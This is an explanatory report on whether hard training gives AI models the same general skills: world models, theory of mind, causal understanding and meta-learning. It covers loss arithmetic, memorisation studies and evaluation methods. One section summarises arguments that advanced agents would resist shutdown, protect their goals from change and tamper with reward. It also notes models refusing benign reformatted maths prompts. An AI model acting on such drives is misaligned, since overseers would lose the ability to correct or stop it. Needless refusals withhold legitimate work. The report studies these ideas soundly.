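# Do hard training tasks give AI models the same general skills? World models, theory of mind, causal understanding and meta-learning

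## The claim and the terms it needs

A general-purpose model is an AI system trained on broad data or many tasks that people use for tasks it wasn't specifically trained to do. Large language models such as GPT and Claude are examples. Some researchers argue that hard enough training will give all such models the same few general skills, because those skills are the most efficient way to do well. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), Gwern Branwen made this argument about models trained to predict text. The skills mentioned most often are modelling the world, modelling other minds, understanding cause and effect, and learning how to learn. Each is a candidate *convergent skill*, meaning a skill that many different training tasks reward, so that models trained on different tasks would tend to acquire it.

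### A detective story

In March 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, gave an example in a public conversation with NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang (transcribed as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, 2023). In it, a language model has read a detective novel up to the last page. The detective has gathered everyone in one room and is about to name the culprit, and the model has to predict the next word.

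Suppose the novel takes place in a snowbound country house. The body was still warm at breakfast, so the doctor puts the death in the small hours, when the nephew has no alibi. An AI model needs a world model to keep track of who was in which room and which doors the butler locked at eleven, and so rule out the guests who couldn't have got into the study. A warm body usually means a recent death, but somebody had built up the study fire. A model with causal understanding can work out that the heat kept the body warm for longer, move the time of death back to the evening, and clear the nephew.

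The secretary keeps searching for the will in a desk that the victim emptied just before dying. The killer watched the victim empty it, so the secretary, who still believes the will is there, is not the killer. Working this out takes theory of mind. Finally, the victim's diary is in a cipher that the author invented for this book. The detective decodes two entries early on but never reads out the last one. A model that has learned how to learn can pick up the rule from the two decoded entries and use it to read the last.

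Each of these skills would help a model assign more probability to the right name, but so would simpler methods. The model could rely on the fact that the culprit in a whodunit is seldom the obvious suspect, or, if the novel is famous, recall the ending, which probably appears many times in the training data. A *shortcut* is a rule that scores well on the training tasks without the skill they were meant to require.

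Models have become good at detective problems. In 2023, GPT-4 solved fewer than 40% of one set of mystery puzzles, well below people, according to *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative* (2025). *Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) adapted a tabletop detective game with open-ended questions and cases of 1,900 to 4,000 words. Over nine months of 2025, models rose from the lower quartile of the human comparison group to about the top 5%, though they did worse on the longer cases.

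Good scores don't show how models reach their answers. *WHODUNIT* (Gupta, 2025) tested three versions of GPT-4 on out-of-copyright mysteries, with the characters' names either left alone or changed. The models reliably named the culprit in the original texts, but their accuracy dropped with some substitutions, especially widely recognised names. Because the clues had not changed, the models seem to have relied on a shortcut, though the famous names might also just have been distracting.

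### Loss, reward and policy

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network takes in the tokens so far and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. During training, a program compares this forecast with the token that actually followed and computes a *loss*, a number for how bad the forecast was. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token:

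loss = −log₂ p(actual next token)

The loss is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A model that can't tell which of six suspects is guilty gives each name a probability of 1/6 and has a loss of about 2.6 bits. A model that gives the right name a probability of 90% has a loss of about 0.15 bits. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. Nothing in this procedure refers to rooms, motives or ciphers, so if a skill appears, it is because weights that implement it give a lower loss.

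Reinforcement learning works from consequences instead of a fixed text. An agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a *reward*, which is a number for how well it is doing: a point for a won game, say, or for a correct answer. Its *policy* is what selects the actions. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes this as

aₜ ~ π(· | hₜ, g)

Here aₜ is the action at step t, hₜ is the history of observations and earlier actions, g is the task, and the policy π assigns each possible action a probability. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward. A language model is also a policy, with the text so far as the history and the next token as the action, so developers can train one network both ways.

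Models are usually trained in two stages. In Sutskever's account, as NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023) summarises it, the network learns to predict text in the first stage, and in the second its developers communicate what they want from it. Sutskever held that the second stage, which includes reinforcement learning, adds no new knowledge. That now looks too simple as an explanation of where skills come from. Leelawat and Griffin associate about half of the improvement on their detective cases with a jump that came with reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before answering. One of their examples, DeepSeek-R1, learned to do this by reinforcement learning. So the claim about convergent skills has to cover training on reward as well as on prediction.

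### The four skills

Researchers use *world model* to mean several things. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, use it for a representation of the present state. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose network reduces the camera image to a position on a floor plan, and they leave the effects of actions to future work. The survey *World Models* (2026) reserves the term for a predictor that captures how an environment changes over time and how that change depends on an agent's actions. Zhu notes that others apply it to video generators and learned simulators.

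This report uses "world model" in the predictive sense, to mean information inside a system that can be used to predict how its environment changes, including in response to actions. The vacuum cleaner's position on its floor plan is only part of a world model, which also needs a rule for how that position changes when the wheels turn. A video generator qualifies to the extent that it can be used to predict the results of a given action. Many fall short because they were trained on footage with no record of actions, so their predictions average over whatever the people in the footage tended to do. For a language model reading fiction, the environment is the house in the story.

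A world model predicts what would follow from an action, so it is also different from a policy, which chooses the action. A thermostat can have a working policy, such as turning the heat on below 19 degrees, without predicting anything.

*Theory of mind* is the ability to infer what others believe, want and intend, and to predict their behaviour from it. Cases where somebody is wrong are especially revealing. To predict which desk the secretary will search, a model needs to know where the secretary thinks the will is, rather than where it actually is. The definition doesn't require empathy or inner experience. Branwen's example is a dinner at which a dozen guests scheme for power as they talk. A model that couldn't track who knows what would repeatedly mispredict what they say next.

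*Causal understanding* is the ability to predict both what tends to occur together and what happens when someone changes something from outside. Setting a variable from outside, rather than observing its value, is called an *intervention*. A falling barometer is a sign of rain, but pushing the needle down by hand will not cause rain. A system that had learned only which things occur together could forecast rain correctly from the barometer and still wrongly predict rain after someone pushed the needle. The computer scientist Judea Pearl adds a further level, which concerns what would have happened had things gone differently. Causal understanding overlaps with world modelling because an agent's own action is an intervention, so evidence for one will often be partial evidence for the other. The two are still distinct, since a model might accurately predict the effects of its own moves in one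 game but be unable to predict the effects of a change in the rules.

*Meta-learning* is learning, over many tasks, a procedure for learning new tasks quickly. Language models use such a procedure for *in-context learning*, which means adapting to a task from examples or feedback in the input, with no change to their weights. No training text contained the cipher in the diary, so the weights can hold a method for working out ciphers but not the key to this one. The key is available only while the decoded entries are in the input. For Branwen, in-context learning was the great surprise of GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020. GPT-3 was trained only to predict the next word in a large body of internet text, yet it could learn new tasks from a few examples.

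### What training selects and what agents seek

AI safety also has an older argument that very different systems will end up alike, but it is about goals rather than skills. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Stephen Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. These include improving oneself, protecting one's goals from modification, protecting oneself from harm and acquiring resources. In a talk from the same year, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It can't play once it is switched off, so if it is capable enough, it will try to stop people from switching it off.

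Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned this into the thesis that some aims raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. These aims are called *convergent instrumental goals*. They differ from skills, which are things an agent can do rather than things it pursues.

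The word "instrumental" is ambiguous because a skill can be useful to the training process or to an agent. If weights with the skill give a lower loss, training tends to keep it, whether or not the network has any goals. An agent, by contrast, can work out that the skill would serve its goals and try to acquire it. Richard Ngo's *Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment* (2021) separates what an optimiser instils because it improves performance from what a trained system infers for itself. A commenter on the post doubted that "instrumental" is the right word for properties that are not goals, such as the edge detectors inside an image network.

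Anthropic researchers found a similar case when they studied how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. According to Scott Alexander's (2026) summary in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, the network represents its position in the line along a coiled curve in a six-dimensional space and compares positions by rotating the curve. Training produced this mechanism because it helps with prediction, and this explanation doesn't assume that Claude wants to count characters. Alexander draws a comparison with people, who don't think about survival or reproduction when they do arithmetic, even though evolution shaped them for both.

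Of Bostrom's five goals, cognitive enhancement comes closest to a skill, since an agent that pursues it is trying to reason better. (Omohundro's talk also includes a drive to model oneself, which is close to what researchers now call situational awareness.) But Bostrom put limits on this goal that also matter for claims about convergent skills, because which abilities are worth having depends on the agent's goals and situation. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for knowledge of its own, and one that never bets loses little by holding incoherent beliefs. He also gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and digests part of its own brain. The same limit applies to training, since, as Ngo points out, agents trained only on a very simple task will never acquire complex cognitive skills.

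The two kinds of convergence can overlap. Ngo predicts that rich enough environments and hard enough objectives will directly instil some goals, such as self-preservation, because agents with those goals score better. Even so, evidence about skills is not evidence about goals, since a model could be excellent at reading other minds without aiming to stay in operation. Convergence on goals mostly depends on skills, because Bostrom expects more intelligent agents to recognise their instrumental reasons more reliably, which already assumes considerable skill.

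### Three claims in one

The idea that training on hard tasks gives models the same general skills combines three claims. The first, usefulness, is that a skill helps with many different tasks. The second, discovery, is that models learn the skill in training. The third, sameness, is that different models end up with the same version of it. Any of these can be true while the others are false, so the sections that follow test all three.

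Usefulness is the easiest part of the claim to accept and to overstate. Two chess programs might learn the same opening line, which would show discovery and sameness, but the line is no help outside chess. It is harder to tell how much of what a system learns from chess, or from text, is useful elsewhere. Researchers look for *transfer*, which is when training on one task improves a model's performance on another task it wasn't trained on.

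Before GPT-3, Branwen's doubts were about discovery. Branwen accepted that a model with a low enough loss would have to be intelligent, but asked how anyone could show that training would ever get the loss that low. In the detective novel, the culprit's name on the last page is one token in perhaps a hundred thousand, and solving the case instead of guessing reduces the loss on that token by about two and a half bits. Training may sooner find a shortcut that achieves most of that reduction. Training also searches locally, by small adjustments, so it can miss behaviours that would score very well. Ngo's example is reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the mechanism that gives it reward. Ngo does not expect the optimiser to instil this directly, because an agent is so unlikely to stumble on it during training.

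"The same skills" can mean that two models succeed and fail on the same problems or, more strongly, that they represent those problems in similar ways internally. One model might keep something like a running map of the country house, while another might search back through the text for a guest's last known position whenever it matters. They could score the same on ordinary mysteries, yet a story told out of order could cause only one of them to fail. The difference matters in practice because a tool built to read the first model's map would not work on the second model.

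## Why predicting hard text might force general skills

A model can predict most of the characters on a page from spelling, grammar and stock phrases, without understanding the objects or motives the text describes. *The Scaling Hypothesis* argues that once a model has learned these patterns, most of its remaining loss must come from passages where they don't help.

### From spelling to motives

Branwen gives rough figures for a model's loss per character as it trains. Before it has learned anything about text, the model gives equal probability to all 256 possible values of a byte, which usually stores one character, so its loss is 8 bits. Learning how often each letter and the space occur lowers the loss to about 5 bits. Learning which words exist, and how punctuation and plurals work, lowers it to 3 or 4. The model then learns which words go together, so that "Washington" becomes more likely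 soon after "Jefferson", and the loss falls below 3 bits. At around 2 bits it has learned enough about word order for its sentences to make sense.

From here on, each improvement is small and takes longer. One of Branwen's examples is a sentence saying that Janelle ate some ice cream because she likes sweet things. A model that can't connect names with pronouns has to guess between "he" and "she", which adds one bit to its loss. That is less than 0.02 bits per character over the sentence's 70 or so characters, although any human reader would notice the mistake. Describing somebody as alive and then, ten sentences later, as dead adds less than 0.0001 bits per character.

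Branwen estimates that people can predict text with a loss of about 0.7 bits per character, more than 0.4 bits lower than the models of 2020, and claims that this gap contains nearly everything we would call thinking. For example, a model that predicts ice cream will melt in the freezer lacks some causal understanding, so its loss is higher on texts that mention freezers.

Training on hard passages doesn't always encourage general skills, though. A model can learn a separate routine for a very common situation, and it may see too few cases of a very rare one to do more than memorise the answer. Branwen expects the pressure towards general skills to come from the cases in between, which are similar but not identical.

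### What one bit is worth

Suppose a skill saves one bit on one character in every 10,000. It lowers the average loss by 0.0001 bits per character, which a developer would hardly notice on a loss curve. But over a trillion characters of text it saves 100 million bits, and the model only has to learn it once.

This shows that there is an incentive to learn the skill, since a model with it has a lower loss than an otherwise identical model without it. It doesn't show that training will find the skill, because gradient descent, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, doesn't compare finished models. It only makes small changes to the weights that reduce the loss on the current batch.

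One problem is dilution, because only about 100 characters in a batch of a million need the skill. Even the complete skill would save only 100 bits out of a total of roughly a million, and that total varies by much more than 100 bits between batches by chance. But over many thousands of batches, chance differences tend to cancel out while a small but consistent training signal adds up, so dilution may only slow learning.

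The problem is worse if a skill has parts that are useless on their own. In the detective story, keeping a record of what the secretary saw saves no bits unless the model also uses it to predict where the secretary will search, and the model can't use a record it doesn't keep. If the network has neither part, a small step toward either one barely changes the loss, so the potential saving of 100 million bits has almost no effect on the direction in which training moves the weights.

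So the argument needs some premises that the arithmetic doesn't supply:

- The network has enough capacity for the skill on top of everything else it is learning.
- The text contains enough varied cases that call for the skill.
- No shortcut gives the same saving more cheaply.
- A path of small improvements leads from the starting weights to the skill, so that the optimiser can reach it.

Branwen had doubts about most of these premises. Logical reasoning might be so thinly spread through human writing that a model would need more text than exists. Models might be far too small, or have an architecture that can't handle abstraction. Or training might go smoothly but only teach the model more facts. He replies that GPT-3 worked, using a simple and already dated design with more data and computing power than anyone had been willing to risk on it. But he also says that, as far as he knows, nobody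 had predicted quantitatively that this would happen where it did, and that nobody could say what a larger model would learn. GPT-3's success is good evidence that training can produce the skills GPT-3 had, but weaker evidence about any other skill, for which one or more of the premises might fail.

### Memorising or finding the rule

Researchers can test the premise about shortcuts directly, because memorising is a shortcut available on almost any task. In Branwen's example of addition, a network can probably store tens of thousands of worked sums in the space it would need for a general procedure for adding. If the data contain few sums, memorising them is the simpler solution. But every new sum takes more space to memorise, while the procedure stays the same size, so with enough sums the procedure becomes the simplest way to predict the answers.

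In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-style models on random sequences to measure how much a network can store. Random sequences contain no pattern to learn, so the models could succeed only by memorizing them. However much random data the models were trained on, they stored no more than about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a network would need about 28 million weights to store the one-bit answers at all 100 million places in the example above. It would need 280 million weights for ten times as much text, while a general rule would stay the same size.

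The team then trained models on web text, after removing duplicates. As the amount of text approached a model's capacity, its predictions on new text got worse, but once the text exceeded that capacity, the predictions rapidly improved. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model that can no longer store each example separately has to share information between examples, which leads it to general patterns. Today's language models train on far more text than they can store. Meta trained a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves room to store about 0.002 bits per token. The model could still memorise passages that appear many times, such as the ending of a famous novel, but it has to handle most of its data in some other way.

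*Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) reports a similar change in models of three sizes. As the training set grew, the models became worse at recovering examples they had trained on and better at recovering new ones, until the two rates met. The training loss alone doesn't show whether a model has made this change. In the mathematical model of *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the training loss falls steadily however many different tasks there are. The loss on new data also falls steadily with many tasks, but with few tasks it rises as the model memorises.

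These results fit Branwen's argument that varied data makes memorising too hard. But other factors also help determine what a network learns. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences from a set of Markov chains, which are random processes where the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present one. Each chain had ten states and its own table of probabilities, and the network had to predict the next state in a sequence.

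It could do this by memorising the tables, recognising which chain a sequence came from and looking up the answer. Or it could find the earlier places in the sequence where the current state occurred and count what came next. This general rule works on chains the network has never seen, so it is a simple case of in-context learning. Memorising gives better predictions on the training chains, because the network can recognise a familiar chain from a shorter sequence than the general rule needs.

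The networks memorised the training data when it contained fewer than about 94 chains and learned the general rule when it contained more. The change was sharp, and at the threshold the result depended on the random seed. Of 64 networks trained on 94 chains, some learned the rule early, while others still hadn't after 50,000 training steps.

Gibson and colleagues explain this as a race between two circuits, or groups of weights that work together. The network relies more on whichever circuit currently predicts better, so that circuit gets more of the training signal, and the other stops developing even if it would eventually have been better. To test this, they slowed learning in the circuit for the general rule without changing the data, loss or architecture. The networks then needed about twice as many chains to learn the rule. When the researchers instead sped up memorising, by identifying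 the current chain for part of the network, the networks needed about ten times as many. The first result is the clearest evidence that an incentive doesn't determine by itself what a network learns, because the incentive hadn't changed.

The general rule is also hard for gradient descent to find because it has two parts. One layer of the network records, with each state, the state before it. The next layer finds earlier places where that recorded state matches the present one and reads off the state that followed. Neither layer is much use without the other, and to a first approximation the loss is flat around the point where training gets stuck before the rule appears. A closer calculation found two weak statistical biases that happen to push training towards the rule. One is that a sequence is slightly more likely than chance to return to its state from two steps earlier, which makes attention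 to the previous state slightly useful. Removing this bias in a simplified network made that attention build up more slowly at first. The data may not contain a helpful bias of this kind for every skill.

Learning a rule doesn't mean that a network will keep it. With between 94 and roughly 7,000 chains, the networks learned the general rule and later lost it as they memorised the tables. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found the same order in three other tasks: estimating the mix of balls in an urn, fitting a linear equation to noisy data, and labelling items. They explain it as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity:

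η = γN^(1−α) · ΔL(D) − ΔK(D)^β

η is how strongly the network favours memorising, with zero meaning an even balance. N is the number of training steps and D is the number of different tasks. ΔL is how much lower the training loss is with memorising. The last term is how much more complex memorising is, which the researchers estimated by compressing the code and data that each solution needs. Early in training N is small, so the difference in complexity matters more and the network follows the simpler general rule. Later the difference in loss matters more, and the network shifts towards memorising. More tasks delay this shift because they make memorising more complex.

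After Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the constants α, β and γ, the formula predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly, without any information about the networks' weights. In the equation-fitting task, it explained 97% of the variance on average. They also found that wider networks memorised more, so Branwen's view that larger models generalise better holds only if the data grow too.

This order only seems to contradict Branwen, who expects memorising to come first because it is quick to learn. Which solution is simpler depends on the task. Counting what follows a state takes less machinery than storing a hundred tables, but a short list of sums takes less than a procedure for addition. Branwen's argument is also about what happens as the data grow, whereas a network later loses the rule when it keeps training on the same limited set of tasks.

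*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) shows both effects in diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step. Models trained on fewer than 4,096 examples from an artificial grammar produced valid strings only by copying those examples. With more examples, models first learned the rules of the grammar and only later began to copy, after a time that grew in proportion to the number of examples. This suggests that late memorising is a smaller problem for large language models, which see most of their text only a few times. GPT-3's training, for example, covered only about half of its dataset.

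All of these experiments except the one on web text used artificial tasks, where the researchers knew the general rule in advance and could count the tasks. Nobody knows how many different scenes with a mistaken character a model has to read before tracking beliefs becomes simpler than memorising what people in such scenes usually do.

### One broad skill or many narrow ones

Even a model that has stopped memorising may not have the skills Branwen describes. Addition works for any two numbers, so it is a general rule, but it doesn't help solve a murder. A model might reach a low loss by learning thousands of rules like this, none of which amounts to causal understanding or theory of mind.

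The blogger nostalgebraist made a version of this objection in *larger language models may disappoint you* (nost, 2021). Nostalgebraist accepts much of the pretraining argument, including that loss will keep falling as developers add data and computing power, and that a model that predicted human writing perfectly would have a large share of human abilities, but disputes that developers can afford the scale needed to make models noticeably smarter. Most of the abilities we care about might appear only with the last small reduction in loss, which might require scaling up by a hundred more factors of ten instead of one.

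The shape of the loss is part of the reason. Raising the probability of the right token from 1% to 2% lowers the loss by one bit, as much as raising it from 50% to 100%. Training therefore favours small improvements to the worst predictions, and because the data include every kind of writing, a larger model's extra capacity gets spread thinly over all of it. After reading a huge number of samples, nost saw no stable skills in them, only stretches of success and failure that seemed to come from "barely-coupled subsystems". In one GPT-3 sample, a summary of a Harry Potter film has Dumbledore die and then turn up alive in the hospital wing, before the text becomes a cheerful film review. In nost's view, larger models go longer before failing like this, but the failures are just as bad.

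nost also pointed out that GPT-3, when given worked examples in its input, did only about as well on most tasks as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that had been fine-tuned on each task. This comparison is hard to interpret, as the post admits. It could mean that the extra size had achieved little, or that giving a model examples is a poor way of finding out what it can do.

The forecast that larger models would remain weak at abstract reasoning, compared with their other abilities, has held up badly. Models now beat most people at long detective cases, but much of that improvement came with reasoning models, so it is weaker evidence of what text prediction can do without reinforcement learning. nost no longer endorsed parts of the draft by the time it appeared. The post said that scaling almost never produces a sudden new ability, but a note added later mentions early results from BIG-Bench,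 a large collection of varied tasks, in which some abilities did appear suddenly at around 100 billion weights.

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) explains how abilities could appear suddenly while the overall loss falls smoothly. It proposes that a network's knowledge and skills come in separate units, called quanta, that a network either has or lacks each one, and that it learns the most frequently used units first. Suppose the k-th most used unit is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+α), and lacking a unit adds the same number of bits to the loss each time it would have helped. After the network has learned the first n units, the loss it could still remove is then proportional to 1/n^α. If α is 0.1, halving that loss takes about a thousand times as many units. The overall loss looks smooth because it combines the effects of very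 many units, each learned suddenly.

Michaud and colleagues confirmed this prediction on toy datasets. The evidence for real language models is less direct, because other theories also predict a smooth curve. In one that nost mentions, the rate of improvement depends on how many dimensions the data vary along, and there are no separate units.

If the quanta hypothesis is right, surface patterns would not keep a model from learning rare skills, as Branwen worried they might. The model would learn those skills late, though developers could make it learn a particular skill sooner by adding more text that uses it. But the hypothesis doesn't specify how broad the units are, and nost's objection depends on their breadth.

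A network might be able to learn 1,000 separate facts about causes and effects, such as that freezers harden ice cream, each of which saves one bit in every 10 million characters. A single rule that covered them all would save one bit in every 10,000 characters, like the skill in the earlier example. A network that learned the most often useful things first would therefore learn the rule before any of the facts. But each fact may be easy to learn in small steps, while the rule may have parts that only work together. If the network learns most of the facts first, the rule can save few additional bits, so training does little to favor learning it. A network with the rule and a network with the 1,000 facts would then have nearly the same loss on ordinary text, and would differ only on causes that the training data never described.

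## What would show that a skill was learned

To tell whether a network has learned a general rule or many separate facts, researchers have to test it on cases where the two would give different answers, or look at how it works inside.

### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with known answers. A score well above chance shows that the model isn't guessing, but it doesn't show whether the model used the skill, a shortcut or memorised answers. A test's *construct validity* is how well it measures the ability it claims to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, warns that weak links between tasks and the abilities they are meant to test can lead to poorly supported scientific claims.

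A student who answers a few well-chosen questions about a concept probably understands it, because people misunderstand concepts in fairly predictable ways and the questions catch those mistakes. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that such questions are a valid test for a model only if it misunderstands concepts in the same ways people do. In the paper's tests on literary techniques, game theory and psychological biases, models often misunderstood concepts in ways people don't.

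An average score also doesn't show which items a model got wrong. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) points out that two systems can have the same average even if one fails only on trivial tasks and the other fails only on the hardest. The paper recommends plotting success against difficulty.

*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) studied MNLI, a benchmark in which a model reads two sentences and judges whether the second follows from the first. Small words in the second sentence often reveal the answer. Language models did well on MNLI even when the researchers corrupted the text, which might have meant they had memorised the items. But they did the same on new items in MNLI's style, so the cues in the wording were the better explanation. On new items without cues, every language model still scored 93–98%. The models could therefore draw the inference, but their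 MNLI scores couldn't show this because a model could score just as well by using the cues.

### Altered items

If a model has memorised a test, changing the items should lower its score. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) turned 100 school maths problems from the GSM8K test into templates and produced 50 variants of each with different names and numbers. The 25 models it tested generally did worse on the variants, and the paper suggested that the models were matching patterns instead of reasoning.

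*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated the test with 20 of those models and found a statistically significant change in only 8. Fifty variants of one problem tend to be hard or easy together, so 5,000 variants give much less information than 5,000 unrelated problems. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, and adjusting for this removed the effect in half of the remaining cases. Some models may therefore have been worse only at arithmetic with large numbers.

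A fairer alteration keeps the calculation the same. In *GSM-SEM*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) kept each problem's numbers and answer but changed the story, for example from a spreading plague to a spreading rumour. All 14 models tested, including GPT-5.1, scored lower, by 2.6 to 6.8 percentage points. Part of this drop may come from how the variants were chosen. The researchers kept every variant on which three other models disagreed but discarded many on which those models agreed, which favours problems that at least one model got wrong.

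The effect of changing a test also depends on what is changed. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced the real people and places in documents with fictitious ones. All nine models did significantly worse on questions whose answers changed as a result, but only three did on questions whose answers stayed the same. This suggests that the models had been drawing on what they already knew about the real people and places. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) reformatted competition maths problems in 13 ways. The best models mostly kept their scores, while open-weight models often did much worse. Claude was an exception among the best models because it refused many of the reformatted prompts, which isn't evidence about its mathematical ability.

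### An invented example

Suppose a developer has 100 short stories in which people carry a key between five rooms. Each story ends with a question about where the key is, and a model answers 95 correctly. The developer then writes 100 altered stories with new names and twice as many events, some of them told out of order. The model gets 60 of these right.

Chance is an unlikely explanation. The standard error of the difference is

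√(0.95 × 0.05/100 + 0.60 × 0.40/100) ≈ 0.054

or about 5 points, and the drop is 35. (If the developer made all the altered stories from ten templates, the evidence would be weaker.) Memorised answers can't be the whole explanation either, because a model with nothing else would have to guess among five rooms and would get about 20 altered stories right. A model that solves half of the stories and guesses on the rest would get 60.

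At least four explanations survive:

- The model can solve only half of such stories, but it saw the standard ones in training and remembers their answers.
- It always names the last room mentioned, which happens to be right in 95 standard stories and 60 altered ones.
- It tracks the key but assumes that events happened in the order in which the story tells them.
- It can track the key in any order but makes mistakes when a story is long.

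Three further tests would separate them. The table gives the rough score out of 100 that each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | New stories in the standard style | Standard-style stories where the last room mentioned is wrong | Altered stories cut to standard length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a skill plus memory | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Last room mentioned | 95 | 0 | 60 |
| Tracking in the order of telling | 95 | 95 | 60 |
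| Tracking that fails on long stories | 95 | 95 | 95 |

A real model might combine several of these, and its scores would then fall between the rows. Its wrong answers would help show which ones it uses, since a model that uses the shortcut will keep naming the last room. The developer should also give the altered stories to people, in case some are just unclear.

### Transfer to untrained tasks

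To test for transfer, researchers train a model on one task, test it on another, and compare it with an otherwise identical model that wasn't trained on the first task. Without that comparison, a good score on the second task doesn't show that the first one helped. The comparison model should get the same amount of training on an unrelated task, because extra training of any kind might help.

Transfer rules out answers memorised from the first task, but a shortcut can transfer too. A model that always answers with the last room mentioned will do as well on stories about parcels as on stories about keys. It is also hard to find a task that a language model hasn't been trained on, since the training text contains examples of almost everything. A model that does well on many tasks may also have many narrow skills instead of a broad one. Dhar and colleagues argue that researchers can measure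 how widely a model succeeds without assuming that a single ability explains its success.

### Probes

Tests of behaviour can't show how a network reaches its answers, so researchers also examine its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. A *probe* is a small model trained to read a given quantity, such as the position of the key, from these activations. Researchers record the activations for many inputs where they know the quantity's correct value, train the probe on some of them and test it on the rest. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain enough information for it to work out the value.

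The network may never use the information that a probe finds in its activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) explains that researchers train the probe separately, and that its accuracy doesn't depend on what the network does with the activations afterwards. The activations can also contain information that the training task didn't cause the network to keep. If a story contains the word "was", for example, later layers can still encode the past tense because nothing in training removed it.

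Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) demonstrated this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, using the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They trained networks only on sentence pairs in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still detected the tense of new sentences with 78–83% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was almost the same for networks trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information about tense came from ready-made word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words at the network's input. Accuracy fell to 60–63% in networks that started with random vectors instead.

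A probe can also learn the answers itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave each word a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it, which they called a *control task*. The labels mean nothing, so the probe can only memorise which word has which. One flexible probe identified parts of speech, such as noun and verb, with 97.3% accuracy, but it also got 92.8% of the random labels right. A simpler linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the activations, scored 97.2% and 71.2%. The difference between the two scores is called *selectivity*. It was 26 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the flexible one, so the linear probe's success is better evidence that the network itself encodes parts of speech.

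Control tasks can also mislead. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that prompts the model got 74% of random labels right. By this measure it was the least selective of the probes compared, but another test in the paper suggested otherwise. Random labels depend only on the word, so activations that make the word easy to identify also make the labels easy to learn.

A control has to rule out the specific shortcut a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether copying in a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning would lead to the right answer. Earlier states worked more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting how early a state was. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the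 real labels than on the shuffled ones.

A second safeguard is to run the same analysis on an untrained network, with the same design but random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper compares a trained network with B randomised copies:

p = (1 + number of randomised copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

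A small p means that a randomised network would rarely give such a good result. With 20 randomised copies, the smallest possible p is 1/21, just under 0.05. In one test, probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, classified film reviews as positive or negative with accuracy well above chance, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies.

The paper also tested a probe that reads the latitude and longitude of places from a small language model. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in position. With randomised layers, this fell to about 38% by the last layer. The trained layers did only slightly better than the randomised ones, although the difference was statistically clear by the last layer. So the model does compute something about geography, but without the comparison to randomised layers, the probe's results would have greatly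 overstated how much its layers contribute.

Neither safeguard shows that the network *uses* the information the probe detects. The probe may even be detecting a different property that correlates with the target. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) found that probes could beat chance on a property that was absent from the activations, as long as a correlated one was present.

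### Changing what is inside

Researchers test whether a network uses a piece of information by changing that information and watching the output. In *activation patching*, they save activations from one input and paste them into the network while it processes another. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) used prompts such as "The king from Paris said that". If researchers replace the activations for "king" with those for "queen" and the model then continues with "she", something in the pasted activations affects its choice of pronoun.

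This rules out information that has no effect, but the edit may create a state the network would never reach by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found this problem across a wide range of methods. Liu and Chen planted extra pathways in four language models to show how such edits can mislead. The pathways stayed inactive on every normal prompt tested, so the models' answers didn't change, but an unnatural edit could activate them. When the researchers searched for the edits that best switched the pronoun, 81–100% of the successful edits relied mostly on planted pathways, except where the researchers had disguised the pathways as normal activity.

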